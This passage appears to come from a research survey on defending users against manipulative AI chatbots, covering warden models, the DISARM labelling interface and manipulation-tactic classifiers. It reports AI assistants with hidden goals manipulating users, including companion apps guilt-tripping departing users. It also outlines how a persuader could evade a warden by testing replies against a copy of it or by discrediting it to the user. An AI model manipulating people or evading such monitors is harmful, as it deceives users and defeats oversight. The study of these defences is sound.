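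A warden, too, may lose very little if it reads only the current conversation and stores no profile of its user. Shen and colleagues asked four models to predict from a conversation how far the user's belief would move. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.460 with the real shifts when it saw only the conversation and the initial rating, and 0.453 when it also had the user's demographics and personality scores. Only one of the four models, DeepSeek-V3.1, improved noticeably with the added data, from 0.384 to 0.424.

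But personality scores are a weak kind of personal information. A broker might learn more from knowing that someone's rent is due on Friday than from knowing that they are conscientious. The evidence on tailoring is also mixed. Wachowiak and colleagues cite an earlier study in which messages tailored to the reader's personality and values were more persuasive than generic ones.

The warden study also lasted only one session. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a summary of a long survey, and the rest had no information about the user. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly through repeated use, whether or not it had information about them. Personal information affected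 how people sought advice and what they disclosed. These chatbots weren't selling anything, but a persuader that someone has talked to every day for months may have an advantage that no test of a warden has measured.

### Simulated users

To compare many wardens cheaply, Wachowiak and colleagues built COAX-BENCH, a benchmark in which LLMs also play the users. Its 14 scenarios include versions of the four tasks above. Others involve an impostor who wants classified files, a sales representative who tries to move a nonprofit from a $700 plan to a $1,200 plan it doesn't need, and an AI in a sealed test environment that asks its safety operator for internet access. The researchers ran 16,212 conversations with models from seven families, including Claude, GPT and Llama. The final runs cost about four cents per conversation for all the models involved, so expense is unlikely to stop anyone from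 using a warden.

In the main set of runs, the persuader was the strongest model of its family and the user was the weakest. Persuaders succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden and 12.3% with one. The warden also lowered honest agents' success rate by 14.8 percentage points. It therefore prevented about 1.5 points of manipulation for each point of good advice lost, compared with about four in the human study. One likely reason is that the simulated users followed the warden's advice extremely closely, even when it was wrong.

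The most encouraging result is that a weak warden provided almost nine-tenths of the protection of a strong one, though the strong wardens did significantly better. Persuaders succeeded in 13.5% of conversations when the warden was as weak as the user, 12.8% with a mid-tier warden, and 10.8% when the warden was the same model as the persuader. Every warden in these runs came from its persuader's model family, which may matter for errors that related models share. The result gives some support to Vitalik Buterin's hope that a slightly weaker analyzer would be enough. The support is limited because the gap between a small commercial model and a large one may be very different from the gap between a defender and a superintelligent persuader.

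A weak warden is also no more capable than the user it protects, because they are the same model. What it adds is a separate position. It has no conversation to keep up, and its only task is to look for trouble. That raises the question of whether the user could simply be told to do the looking. <br>

In a second set of runs, Wachowiak and colleagues gave some simulated users no warden, only an instruction to be skeptical. It listed warning signs such as urgency and flattery, and advised asking for evidence and delaying rather than agreeing to something doubtful. The instruction worked about as well as some of the wardens but less well than several others. A paragraph of instructions may therefore give an AI agent that shops or negotiates on someone's behalf much of the protection of a warden without a second model. A person who reads such a paragraph at the start, however, may have forgotten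 it by the eighth message, and the warning in Salvi and colleagues' e-book study had no significant effect on sales.

The same runs provide the best evidence that the warden's advice matters, not only its warning. The researchers compared ordinary wardens with ones that could send only a fixed risk warning. The persuader's success was 23 points lower when the warden could explain what was wrong and recommend a response. Nobody has repeated this comparison with people.

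The wardens' risk ratings only partly distinguished persuaders from honest agents. Wardens sent high-risk notes more than twice as often about persuaders as about honest agents. But medium-risk notes were 15 points more common in conversations with honest agents, so a medium-risk note was slight evidence that the other party was honest. An obvious change to try would be having the warden send notes only when it rates the risk as high.

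Among the small models tested as wardens, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 3 4B offered the best balance between stopping persuaders and sparing honest agents. Anyone can download Gemma, and it is small enough to run on a laptop, so a user could have a warden without sending their conversations to another company. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest this as a way to protect privacy.

All these comparisons assume that simulated users react to wardens roughly as people do, but there is good reason to doubt this. When the researchers ran the four tasks from the human study with simulated users, no single model predicted people's decisions well, because each model's decisions varied too little. Averages over several models came closer, especially for persuasion without a warden. The warden's effect on simulated users matched its effect on people only in the investment task.

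*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) finds a related problem by comparing simulated customers with 2,790 real sales conversations with recorded outcomes. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. The simulations were least accurate about people who decided not to buy. A benchmark that uses simulated users like these may therefore give a warden more chances to intervene than it would have with real people, and may represent customers who resist less accurately. COAX-BENCH is useful for choosing which wardens to test on people, but its percentages are not estimates of how many people a warden would protect.

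### When a warden does more good than harm

Whether to use a warden depends on how often conversations are hostile. Let G be the drop in the persuader's success in hostile conversations, L the loss of good decisions in honest ones, b the base rate of hostile conversations, and k the cost of one manipulated decision relative to one lost good decision. The warden is worth having if

b · k · G > (1 − b) · L,

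which means that the base rate has to exceed

b\* = L / (L + kG).

With the human results, G is 35.0 and L is 8.6. If both errors are equally bad, the break-even base rate is 8.6 / 43.6, or about 20%. If being manipulated is ten times as bad as the other error, the rate falls to 8.6 / 358.6, or about 2.4%. The simulation results are less favorable, with G at 22.3 and L at 14.8 in the raw data, and 24.8 and 10.7 in statistical estimates that adjust for differences between scenarios and models.

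| Results used | Break-even, equal costs | Break-even, manipulation ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 20% | 2.4% |
| Simulated users, raw | 40% | 6.2% |
| Simulated users, adjusted | 30% | 4.1% |

Suppose 50 of a user's next 1,000 conversations are hostile. The human figures imply that a warden would prevent 17 or 18 manipulated decisions but lose the user about 82 good ones. That would be a bad trade if all the decisions were about which headphones to buy, but it may be an excellent one if the hostile conversations are attempts to empty a bank account and only the honest ones are about headphones. L is also uncertain. If it were near the top of its plausible range, at 19 points, the break-even rate would be about 35%, assuming that losing a good decision is as harmful as making a manipulated one.

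Nobody knows the real base rate of hostile conversations, and it must vary enormously by setting. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand. Their examples include a chatbot that confirms a user's belief that they are being persecuted, or that writes a user's personal messages in full. Most of these cases don't involve a persuader with a hidden goal, so the figure only roughly indicates how rare serious trouble is with a mainstream assistant. If hostile conversations were that rare, manipulation would have to be about 245 times as harmful as a lost good decision before a permanent warden was worthwhile.

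Companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, are at the other extreme. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how six such apps reply when a user says goodbye. In five of them, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, for instance by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or by making them feel guilty. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. These percentages cover only replies to goodbyes, not whole conversations, and nobody has tested a warden on these apps. But the figures suggest that the break-even rate of 20% is not hard to reach in some settings.

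A sensible user would therefore turn the warden on for some conversations and leave it off for others. Three experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) offer some support for this. Participants made decisions with an AI's recommendation. When a second opinion always appeared beside the recommendation, they followed bad recommendations less often but also rejected more good ones, much as in the warden study. When they could choose when to ask another person for an opinion, they sometimes followed fewer bad recommendations without rejecting more good ones.

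Users have to suspect something before they ask the warden for advice. Among participants who discussed purchases with the hidden-goal agent of Sabour and colleagues, only 13.2% mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive, though nobody had asked them directly. The warden could instead switch on automatically whenever the other party stands to earn money from the decision or requests access to files, and stay off for recipes and homework. This rule would raise the base rate of manipulation among the conversations the warden watches, without requiring a better warden.

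### Persuaders that expect a warden

Every persuader in the study was a standard commercial model prompted to persuade. None had been trained to be persuasive or told that a warden might be reading, whereas real manipulators would have time to adapt.

Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model that predicts how much each possible reply will change the user's mind. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model.

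An attacker could apply the same method to a warden by drafting a dozen replies, testing each on a copy of the warden, discarding those that trigger a note, and sending the most persuasive of the rest. The copy would be easy to get, since Gemini 2.5 Flash was a public product and Wachowiak and colleagues published their prompt. A warden with a secret prompt would be harder to copy, though an attacker could still experiment with similar prompts. The attacker might also undermine the warden by telling the user early on that security tools tend to overreact to brokers, which would be quite convincing after a false alarm or two.

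Such an attacker would have to drop some of its most persuasive material, as the chatbot that hid its intent did in the e-book study. Researchers could measure how much influence the attacker would keep by giving the persuader in the existing setup a copy of the warden and rerunning the four tasks.

The results may also depend on the participants, who were 29.6 years old on average, spoke fluent English and had perfect approval ratings on Prolific. They had to decide before the chat could end, so they couldn't sleep on it or call a relative. Advice to do either might be the most useful note a warden could send to someone under pressure from a salesman.

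## DISARM, an interface that labels manipulation inside the chat

Smith and colleagues built and tested DISARM in 2026. Unlike the warden, which comments on a conversation from outside it, DISARM attaches its warnings to the persuader's own messages, so users can see which phrase may be influencing them and toward what end. The labels come from the manipulative chatbot's own plan, which few real defenders would have. The experiment therefore tests how much accurate labels help, but not how a defender could produce them.

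### What the user sees

Suppose a user asks whether to trust companies with their data, and the chatbot's hidden goal is to get people to share more of it. The chat looks ordinary for the first three replies. Then a notice appears in the middle of the screen, with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and a label for the type of pressure in its latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). Small tags also appear under any earlier replies that used a tactic, so the user learns that the manipulation began while the chat still seemed normal. After a short tutorial, the user can ignore everything except the tags.

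Every reply also has a Scan button. If the chatbot wrote that leading researchers recommend sharing more data, the scan highlights that phrase, labels it an appeal to authority, explains in a sentence how such appeals influence readers, and describes the hidden goal it may serve. A summary styled like a nutrition label counts the manipulative replies, lists the tactics and goals, and ends with a note on what a healthier assistant would have done. During the chat, the summary shrinks to a small button that grows and wiggles whenever the chatbot sends another manipulative reply.

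Smith and colleagues tried an earlier version in interviews with 12 volunteers from their own networks, all aged 22 to 35 and all with a degree or studying for one. It had a permanent panel beside the chat, with running counts and a list of every tactic so far. The volunteers found the panel overwhelming and rarely used it, so the researchers replaced it with the summary. They kept the tags, which people could read without clicking. One volunteer said the tags clarified "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The researchers also delayed the compulsory notice, because it sometimes appeared before people had finished reading the reply it referred to. They made the notice the only interruption, since people may resent repeated warnings or stop noticing them.

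The interviews also led Smith and colleagues to make the chatbot subtler for the main experiment. The first version was so pushy that volunteers often noticed the manipulation without help and had little reason to open the labels. The change makes sense because a defender matters most when users can't see the problem themselves. But the measured benefit therefore applies to a manipulator of roughly that subtlety, and labels might add less against a cruder one.

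### Labels from the manipulator's own plan

The agent runs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with instructions adapted from Shen and colleagues. Before each reply, it reads the user's latest message and chooses at most one of 17 tactics and one of five hidden goals. The goals include making the user dependent on the chatbot, extracting personal data and selling things. The agent may not pursue the same goal twice in a row, must stop using any tactic or goal after three uses, and backs off when the user resists. DISARM displays whatever the agent chose.

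A defender that can't read the plan would have to infer the tactics from the text. Smith and colleagues tried this with an AI classifier but dropped it when its labels hardly matched those of human readers.

Reading the plan shows both what tactic the agent was attempting and why, which the warden couldn't see. A label that reveals the hidden goal nearly gives the user the answer.

Access to an agent's plan is also hard to put to use. Whoever can read the plan can often block the reply as well, an option Smith and colleagues suggest studying. The company running the agent has this access, but it has little reason to reveal a hidden goal that it profits from. An agent could also learn to leave its tactics out of the plan if labels interfered with its goal. In its present form, DISARM would mainly suit an honest company that wants to expose bad habits its model picked up in training, though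 such a company would presumably rather fix the model.

Honest advisers regularly use some of the 17 tactics that Shen and colleagues list, such as praising the user, inspiring hope and citing experts. So even a perfectly accurate plan isn't enough to decide which messages deserve a label.

### What the labels changed

Smith and colleagues recruited 500 people in the United States through Prolific and analyzed results from 488. Participants rated eight statements from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) and gave their confidence in each rating. One statement was that overworking can lead to better outcomes. The software then offered each participant two to four topics on which their belief and confidence were low, and they picked the one they would be most likely to ask a chatbot about. Each participant sent the agent seven to ten messages and then rated the statement again. DISARM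 was present for 238 participants and absent for the other 250.

Participants moved an average of 15.30 points toward the belief the agent was promoting without labels, and 3.30 points with them. After adjustment for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). Individual shifts varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 24 points, so the standardized effect (d) was 0.50. If the shifts are roughly normally distributed, a random participant with labels moved less toward the agent's goal than a random participant without them about 64% of the time.

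The 78% reduction is harder to interpret than the 12-point difference. Because the software selected topics with low initial ratings, some of those ratings would probably have risen on a second try even without a conversation. This affects both groups equally, so it doesn't change the difference between them, but it does change the percentage. If 3 points of the rise would have happened anyway, the labels removed 12.0 of the remaining 12.3 points, nearly all of the agent's influence. If a talk with a neutral assistant would instead have lowered belief by 5 points, the labels removed only 59% of that influence. Smith and colleagues left out the neutral agents that Shen and colleagues had included in their experiment.

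Four of the statements also make the effect of the labels harder to interpret. Three are about the usefulness of AI, for example that it can help with decision making, and the fourth is that companies generally act in users' best interests. A notice that an AI adviser is manipulating you is a fairly good reason to doubt these claims, whatever the adviser has argued. Of the 238 participants with labels, 100 discussed one of these four topics. The effect of the labels didn't differ detectably between topics, which suggests that such doubts don't fully explain it, but with only 14 to 54 participants with labels per topic, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

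The labels made participants much less likely to adopt the agent's view, but did not make them less confident in their final views. Confidence in their ratings rose by about 11 points in both groups.

Trust in the agent fell sharply. On a seven-point scale, agreement that it had good intentions was 5.02 without labels and 3.51 with them (d = 0.84). The intention to act on at least some of its advice fell less, from 4.24 to 3.23 (d = 0.52). This smaller drop isn't necessarily a failure of the labels, since someone can sensibly distrust an adviser and still use part of the advice, though Smith and colleagues see it as a sign that awareness doesn't fully carry over into behavior.

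After these questions, the researchers told everyone that the agent had been manipulative and revealed its hidden goal. In the group without labels, intention to act on the advice then fell to 3.63, which was still above the 3.23 that the labeled group had reported before the reveal. Learning about the manipulation during the conversation may therefore work better than learning about it afterward. The evidence is weak, though, because people may be reluctant to move far from an answer they have just given.

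Trust in AI assistants in general also fell in both groups. Ratings of how honest assistants are about their goals fell from 5.03 to 4.52 without labels and from 4.83 to 4.26 with them. The belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell from 4.61 to 4.18 in the labeled group and barely changed in the unlabeled group. Smith and colleagues repeated these questions only after the reveal, so the drops reflect both the conversation and learning about the deception. The larger drop in the labeled group is still a hint that labels on a manipulative chatbot can make people somewhat warier of trustworthy ones.

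### How users responded to the agent

Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from the participants who had DISARM. A message could belong to more than one category.

| What the user did | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continued without resistance | 40.5% | Thanking the agent for a suggestion |
| Disputed the content | 28.4% | Asking for citations |
| Redirected the agent | 24.0% | Asking about other options |
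| Expressed doubt or emotion | 7.0% | Being unsure whether to believe the agent |
| Confronted the agent's motives | 4.6% | Accusing it of steering toward one option |

People disputed the agent's claims about six times as often as they questioned its motives, even though the labels had described those motives. A user can stop believing a chatbot without accusing it of anything, and has little to gain from arguing with software about its motives.

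These figures don't show that the labels changed how people wrote, because the researchers didn't code messages from the group without labels. Participants had also sent two or three of their roughly eight messages before the notice appeared, so the 40.5% includes replies from people who hadn't yet received a warning. And nearly half of the messages in the "redirected" category asked the manipulative adviser for more specific advice, such as the names of particular stocks, which isn't obviously resistance.

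Participants who resisted less moved further toward the agent's goal. The correlation between the share of unresisting messages and belief shift was 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. Expressing doubt or emotion was associated with a smaller shift (−0.22), as was disputing the content (−0.13). Confronting the agent's motives was not reliably associated with the direction of the shift, but participants who did it more often tended to change their ratings less in either direction.

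Participants chose for themselves whether to argue with the agent or go along, so the results don't show that arguing back protects users. People who already disagreed with the agent had more reason to object and were less likely to change their minds, while people who found it convincing had more reason to write "ok thank you". Their beliefs could explain their replies, rather than the reverse. The agent's instructions also made it back off when users resisted, so objecting may have reduced the amount of manipulation a participant received. A real salesman might push harder instead. An experiment could test whether arguing back helps by telling a random half of users to ask for counterarguments and using an agent that doesn't back off.

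### Persuasion knowledge and forewarning

Smith and colleagues explain their result partly with a theory from consumer research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that earlier theories had ignored what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. Shoppers use this knowledge to interpret advertising and sales talk, and revise their opinions of the product and the seller accordingly. For instance, a customer who recognizes that praise is part of a salesman's job gives it less weight.

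The theory fits DISARM's design well. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes persuasion knowledge as familiarity with common marketing tactics combined with assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve by them. The scans supply both. The theory also suggests why users need the help. A 2000 study by Campbell and Kirmani found that people's inferences about a persuader's motives depend on how readily a motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare, according to *Persuasion and attitude change*, an online summary of research in this field. A user who is reading long replies and thinking about a personal problem may have little spare capacity, and a tag takes almost no effort to read.

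A simpler explanation is that any warning makes people resist. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined experiments in which people learned up to 15 minutes in advance that someone would try to persuade them. In 17 studies that measured attitudes after the message, people who were warned were persuaded about 0.4 standard deviations less than people who weren't, and 94% of the studies found a difference in that direction. Smith and colleagues based their sample size on a similar estimate from a 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains, which found effects of about 0.35 to 0.43 for inoculation and forewarning.

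An effect of 0.4 standard deviations would be 9 to 10 points on the scale that Smith and colleagues used, so their compulsory notice alone could account for most of the 12-point difference, with the tags, scans and summary contributing little. The comparison is rough, because the older experiments mostly used a single prepared message, with the warning before it. Other evidence suggests that details matter, since the warning in the e-book study had no significant effect and wardens protected simulated users better when they explained the problem. An additional group that saw only one sentence, such as "this chatbot may be trying to manipulate you", would have helped to settle the question. Smith and colleagues agree that they can't attribute the effect to any one part of the interface.

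The two explanations imply different drawbacks. Wood and Quinn describe several ways a warning can produce resistance. People may feel that the message threatens their freedom to think what they like and reject it without considering the topic. They may also start collecting arguments for the view they already hold. Neither reaction depends on whether the message is true, so a warning would make people resist an honest doctor's advice just as much. Persuasion knowledge should be more selective. The article *Regulatory Focus and the Use of Persuasion Knowledge* describes it as helping people respond to persuasion in ways that serve their own goals. Someone who understands what an adviser wants can still accept advice that serves them both.

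The trust ratings are more consistent with general suspicion, though they are not decisive. All ten ratings of the agent and its advice became less favorable, including the rating of its capability, even though a hidden goal doesn't directly affect capability. However, the capability rating fell less than the ethics rating, so participants made some distinctions.

Wood and Quinn also found a reason to doubt self-reported beliefs. In 20 studies that measured attitudes after the warning but before the message, people moved 0.37 standard deviations toward the position they expected to hear. When the experimenters canceled the message, the shift largely disappeared. Wood and Quinn think people don't want to seem gullible, and agreeing in advance makes it look as if nobody persuaded them. After a conversation full of manipulation labels, the easiest way to avoid seeming gullible is to report that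 your opinion hasn't changed. Some of the 12 points may therefore reflect how participants wanted to appear. A task with a real purchase or donation would reduce this problem.

### What an honest agent would add

Testing what DISARM does to good advice would take more than adding an honest agent to the experiment. With access to the agent's plan, DISARM would find no tactics to label, so users would see an ordinary chat and the test would show no harm only because the labels were perfect. To measure the harm from false alarms, researchers would have to attach false labels to some honest replies, at about the rate a real classifier would produce them.

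It would also be useful to test DISARM on agents that use manipulative tactics for a beneficial goal. Shen and colleagues gave some agents the same tactics as the harmful ones but a beneficial hidden goal, such as encouraging healthy ways to cope with stress. DISARM would presumably label those replies too. If users then rejected the healthy advice, some people would call it a success because the agent was still manipulating them, and others would call it a loss. The scans might let users decide for themselves by showing the goal beside the tactic, but the existing experiment couldn't test this benefit.

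### After the conversation

Smith and colleagues describe DISARM as inoculation, which in psychology means exposing people to a weakened persuasive message so that they can resist stronger versions later. Wood and Quinn excluded inoculation studies from their review because inoculation gives people arguments about the topic, whereas a forewarning doesn't. DISARM resembles inoculation in that it shows users examples of tactics with explanations. But the tactics are at full strength, and the researchers measured belief immediately after the labeled conversation. To show that DISARM inoculates people, they would need to find that users resist a second manipulative agent without labels.

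Any such resistance would probably fade. *Meta-Analysis Of Solutions To Wide-Spread Misinformation* (Hammel, 2025) found that resistance declines about two weeks after inoculation in almost all cases. The labels' effect on the original belief could fade too, since a user may remember an argument for overworking long after forgetting the label beneath it. Political conversations with AI still had more than a third of their effect after a month, so a follow-up then could show whether the gap between the two groups had narrowed.

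The experiment also required at least seven messages, so participants couldn't respond to a warning in the most obvious way, by closing the chat. Smith and colleagues worry that a defender could become a "protective honeypot", because labels might reassure users that it's safe to keep talking to a manipulative agent as long as the interface points out anything suspicious. Based on the experiment's figures, five labeled conversations with the agent would move a person about 16.5 points if the shifts simply added up, slightly more than a single conversation without labels.

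Earlier research on conflicts of interest gives some support to this worry. Smith and colleagues cite studies in which people gave biased advice too much weight after a disclosure, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. They recommend responses that range from helping users question the agent to giving them a clear way out, such as a new conversation, a different chatbot or a source that isn't an AI. In the next experiment, they would let participants leave at any time and record when and why they left.

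## Classifiers that name manipulation tactics in text and dialogue

DISARM took its labels from the manipulative chatbot's own plan. A defender that has only the text must infer the tactics, and researchers have spent years building software that tries to do this. They define a list of tactics, and people mark the ones they find in a sample of texts. The researchers then either train a model on the marked examples (fine-tuning) or give it the definitions in a prompt. They run it on new texts and count how often its labels match the human ones.

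The method comes from research on news propaganda. In 2019, Giovanni Da San Martino and colleagues had annotators go through about 450 news articles and mark the exact phrases that used any of 18 techniques, such as loaded language, name-calling and appeals to fear. Their online tool Prta highlighted such phrases for readers, much as DISARM's scan does in a chat. SemEval, a yearly language-processing competition, later ran several versions of the task, including some for memes and for languages other than English. A news article addresses all its readers in the same words and they can't reply, whereas in a conversation, whether a sentence is manipulative may depend on what the other person said three messages earlier.

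### Measuring agreement between annotators

A classifier's score means little unless people agree on the right answers. Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two annotators each flag 20 of 100 replies and give the same verdict on 80. If they had each flagged a fifth of the replies at random, they would on average both flag 4% and both pass 64%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. The two annotators agree on only 10 flags, and each also flags 10 replies that the other considers harmless.

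Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can be low for a rare tactic even when annotators agree on most replies. If two annotators each flag 5 of 100 replies and give the same label to 92, kappa is only about 0.16. Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa are similar measures that also work for more than two annotators.

In a pilot for DISARM, two members of Smith and colleagues' team independently labeled 100 of a chatbot's replies. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from .352 to .486. An LLM classifier's kappa with the same two people ranged from .010 to .106, barely better than chance. Ambiguous replies can't explain all of this gap, since the two people labeled the same replies and agreed with each other far more.

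### From movie scripts to chatbots

For *MentalManip* (2024), Wang, Yang and colleagues collected 4,000 dialogues from movie scripts. Three students read each one and decided whether it contained manipulation and, if so, which of 11 techniques it used, such as feigning innocence or playing the victim. All three gave the same yes-or-no answer for 2,915 dialogues, or 73%.

GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, flagged 312 of 899 harmless dialogues as manipulative. It tended to mistake swearing and other general nastiness for manipulation. The much smaller Llama-2-7B flagged all but four. Fine-tuning a model on the dataset raised the best accuracy to 76.8%, but a program that always answered yes would have scored about 69%, the share of dialogues with unanimous answers that were manipulative.

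Naming the technique was harder, and no model scored above 0.49 on F1, the usual measure. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that the model flags) into one number between 0 and 1.

Better prompts improved detection somewhat. In *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (2024), GPT-4o reached 77.8% accuracy on the unanimous dialogues when its prompt included worked examples of the reasoning. In *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, Ma, Na and colleagues (2024) substantially reduced misses by directing the model to each speaker's intent. The benefit may not carry over to AI persuaders, since Pi and colleagues used the same technique in the yes-or-no detector that missed most malicious assistants. They also found that assistants that planned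 their strategy looked less manipulative to the detector but got more compliance from simulated users.

Movie characters manipulate each other more theatrically than most people do. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) therefore uses conversations from reality shows, often with several speakers, and *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) uses 5,000 dialogues, with hesitations and interruptions, from web videos. Both datasets still contain only conversations between people.

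*ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) studied manipulation by chatbots. LLMs wrote conversations between a chatbot and a user, and human annotators reviewed 553 of them. Some prompts told the chatbot to use one of seven tactics, such as guilt-tripping or peer pressure, while others asked it only to be persuasive or only to be helpful. Annotators found manipulation in 84% of the conversations with a prescribed tactic, 75% of the persuasive ones and 10% of the helpful ones.

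Gemini 2.5 Pro scored .91 when deciding whether a conversation was manipulative at all, but between .46 and .64 when identifying individual tactics. A small fine-tuned model did about as well on average, though it was worse at telling whether a conversation was manipulative. Such a model might be small enough to run on a user's own device.

Gemini's F1 score of .91 is less impressive than it looks, because the annotators' figures suggest that roughly two-thirds of the conversations were manipulative, and a program that always answered yes would then score about .80. With that share, Gemini's precision of .87 and recall of .96 would mean it flagged nearly 30% of the harmless conversations. If it flagged harmless conversations at the same rate where only 2% of conversations were manipulative, about 6% of its flags would be correct. Contro and colleagues also expect these detectors to raise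 too many false alarms if used to monitor large numbers of conversations.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) expanded the list to 15 strategies and tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the user. Another instance of GPT-4o scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on every strategy. This judge could read the tested model's private reasoning, which a defensive assistant normally can't. Even so, its total scores correlated at only .459 with human scores, after an adjustment for how harshly each annotator scored.

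One strategy, "strategic sandbagging", means hiding an intention to steer the user behind a show of neutrality. When the researchers told the model DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for this strategy rose. Yue and colleagues suggest that the model had merely become more cautious in its wording. If so, the judge was misclassifying some real neutrality as sandbagging.

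Simulated users scored much lower on resistance in conversations with higher manipulation scores (a correlation of about −.89). This is weak evidence that the labels identify harmful conversations, because the same judge assigned both scores from the same conversation. Seeing more manipulation might have led it to score the user as less resistant.

### Asking a narrower question

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent results, though it didn't require its detectors to name tactics. The study examined assistants that companies put on their websites. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without further instructions, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When a hidden instruction told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited the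 customer's tight finances as a reason.

The researchers did this with 15 models and 540 everyday decisions. They first asked each model for its recommendation 20 times, then made the opposite option the company's goal. The customer's message either disclosed anxiety, lack of money, lack of knowledge or having nobody to ask, or stated the opposite. This produced 619,600 replies. A reply "pushes" if it steers the customer toward the company's option, and it "exploits" if at least one sentence uses what the customer disclosed as a reason or as pressure. Expressing sympathy or explaining the costs doesn't count as exploitation.

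A small fine-tuned model was tested on replies that pushed the customer, half of which were exploitative. It distinguished the exploitative replies from the others with 83% accuracy when it read both the customer's message and the reply, and with 79% accuracy when it read only the reply. LLMs that were prompted but not fine-tuned averaged 62% at best. The small model also did well on replies from GPT and Gemini, although it was trained only on replies from open models.

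The gap between fine-tuning and prompting may be due as much to the question as to the models. Two other LLMs, following more detailed instructions, labeled the replies used for training and testing. They judged whether each reply steered the customer toward the company's option, then checked every sentence for use of the customer's situation. Where two human annotators agreed with each other, these labels matched theirs 96% of the time. LLMs can apparently recognize this kind of manipulation if the question is specific enough. But Jiang and colleagues excluded replies from the detection tests when the two labeling models disagreed, so the 83% probably overstates how well the detector would do on ambiguous replies.

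The customer's message matters because the same words can be fair to one customer and exploitative to another. In one test, the researchers replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now", and had the labeling models judge the reply again. On the 4,226 replies whose label changed, a detector that read only the reply did no better than chance, while one that read both messages was right 96.1% of the time. A tool that highlights suspicious phrases without considering whom they address will make mistakes that more training cannot remove.

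The detector was least reliable when customers had disclosed a vulnerability, which is when they most needed it. For the open models, it missed 15% to 29% of exploitative pushes in these cases, compared with 8% to 16% when the customer had stated the opposite. This may be because comforting and manipulative sentences can both begin by acknowledging that money is tight. The detector also performed worse on a kind of vulnerability that its training hadn't covered.

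False alarms would still be common. When 9.1% of the replies tested were exploitative, the detectors' precision (the share of flagged replies that were exploitative) averaged 67% to 69% across settings that caught anywhere from a few of the exploitative replies to all of them. Half of the replies tested came from assistants with a hidden goal, so precision would be lower on websites where such goals are rare.

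### Why annotators disagree

People agree much more on some questions than on others. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* had raters look only at chatbots' replies to a goodbye. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025) compared the answers of two people and an LLM on whether an attacker in a simulated chat had succeeded.

| Question | Source | Agreement (kappa or alpha) |
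|---|---|---|
| Is this response to a goodbye manipulative? | *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* | .91 to 1.00, depending on the app |
| Does the reply push the company's option? | Jiang and colleagues | .90 |
| Did the attacker succeed? | *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* | .80 |
| Does the reply exploit what the customer disclosed? | Jiang and colleagues | .69 |
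| Is the chatbot manipulative? | Contro and colleagues | .61 |
| Does the movie dialogue contain manipulation? | Wang and colleagues | .60 |
| Does the chatbot use this particular tactic? | Contro and colleagues | .17 to .59, depending on the tactic |
| DISARM pilot labels | Smith and colleagues | .35 to .49 |

The studies used different texts and slightly different measures, so small differences in the table mean little. But the overall pattern suggests that vague categories are part of the problem. In one *ChatbotManip* conversation, a chatbot selling meeting software tells a manager that without the premium version, meetings can feel as if the manager isn't quite succeeding as a leader. The prompt had asked for "negging", or making someone feel bad about themselves so that they comply. A reader could also call this message fear enhancement or an ordinary sales pitch. Of the seven tactics,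 annotators agreed least on negging, although every annotator had earlier matched all the definitions to their tactics without a mistake.

Clearer rules can help annotators agree. When Smith and colleagues classified users' messages to the chatbot, three annotators discussed 30 conversations, revised their rules, and then reached an alpha of .82 on 20 new conversations. That task may have been easier than the DISARM pilot's, because users ask for citations openly. Still, people may be able to agree more than they did in the DISARM pilot if they prepare in a similar way.

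Some of the disagreement among annotators is probably about what counts as manipulation. The annotators in *CogManip* had training and written definitions, yet some gave conversations total scores ranging from 0 to 120, while others used a much narrower range. Flattery in a shop may seem harmless to one person and offensive to another. Many datasets treat the majority's answer as correct, which hides this disagreement. A defender could instead let users choose which tactics they want to hear about.

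Other disagreements depend on facts that aren't in the text, particularly the speaker's intention, so better definitions can't resolve them. For example, a chatbot that says an offer ends tonight could be giving useful information or inventing a deadline, and the sentence alone doesn't show which.

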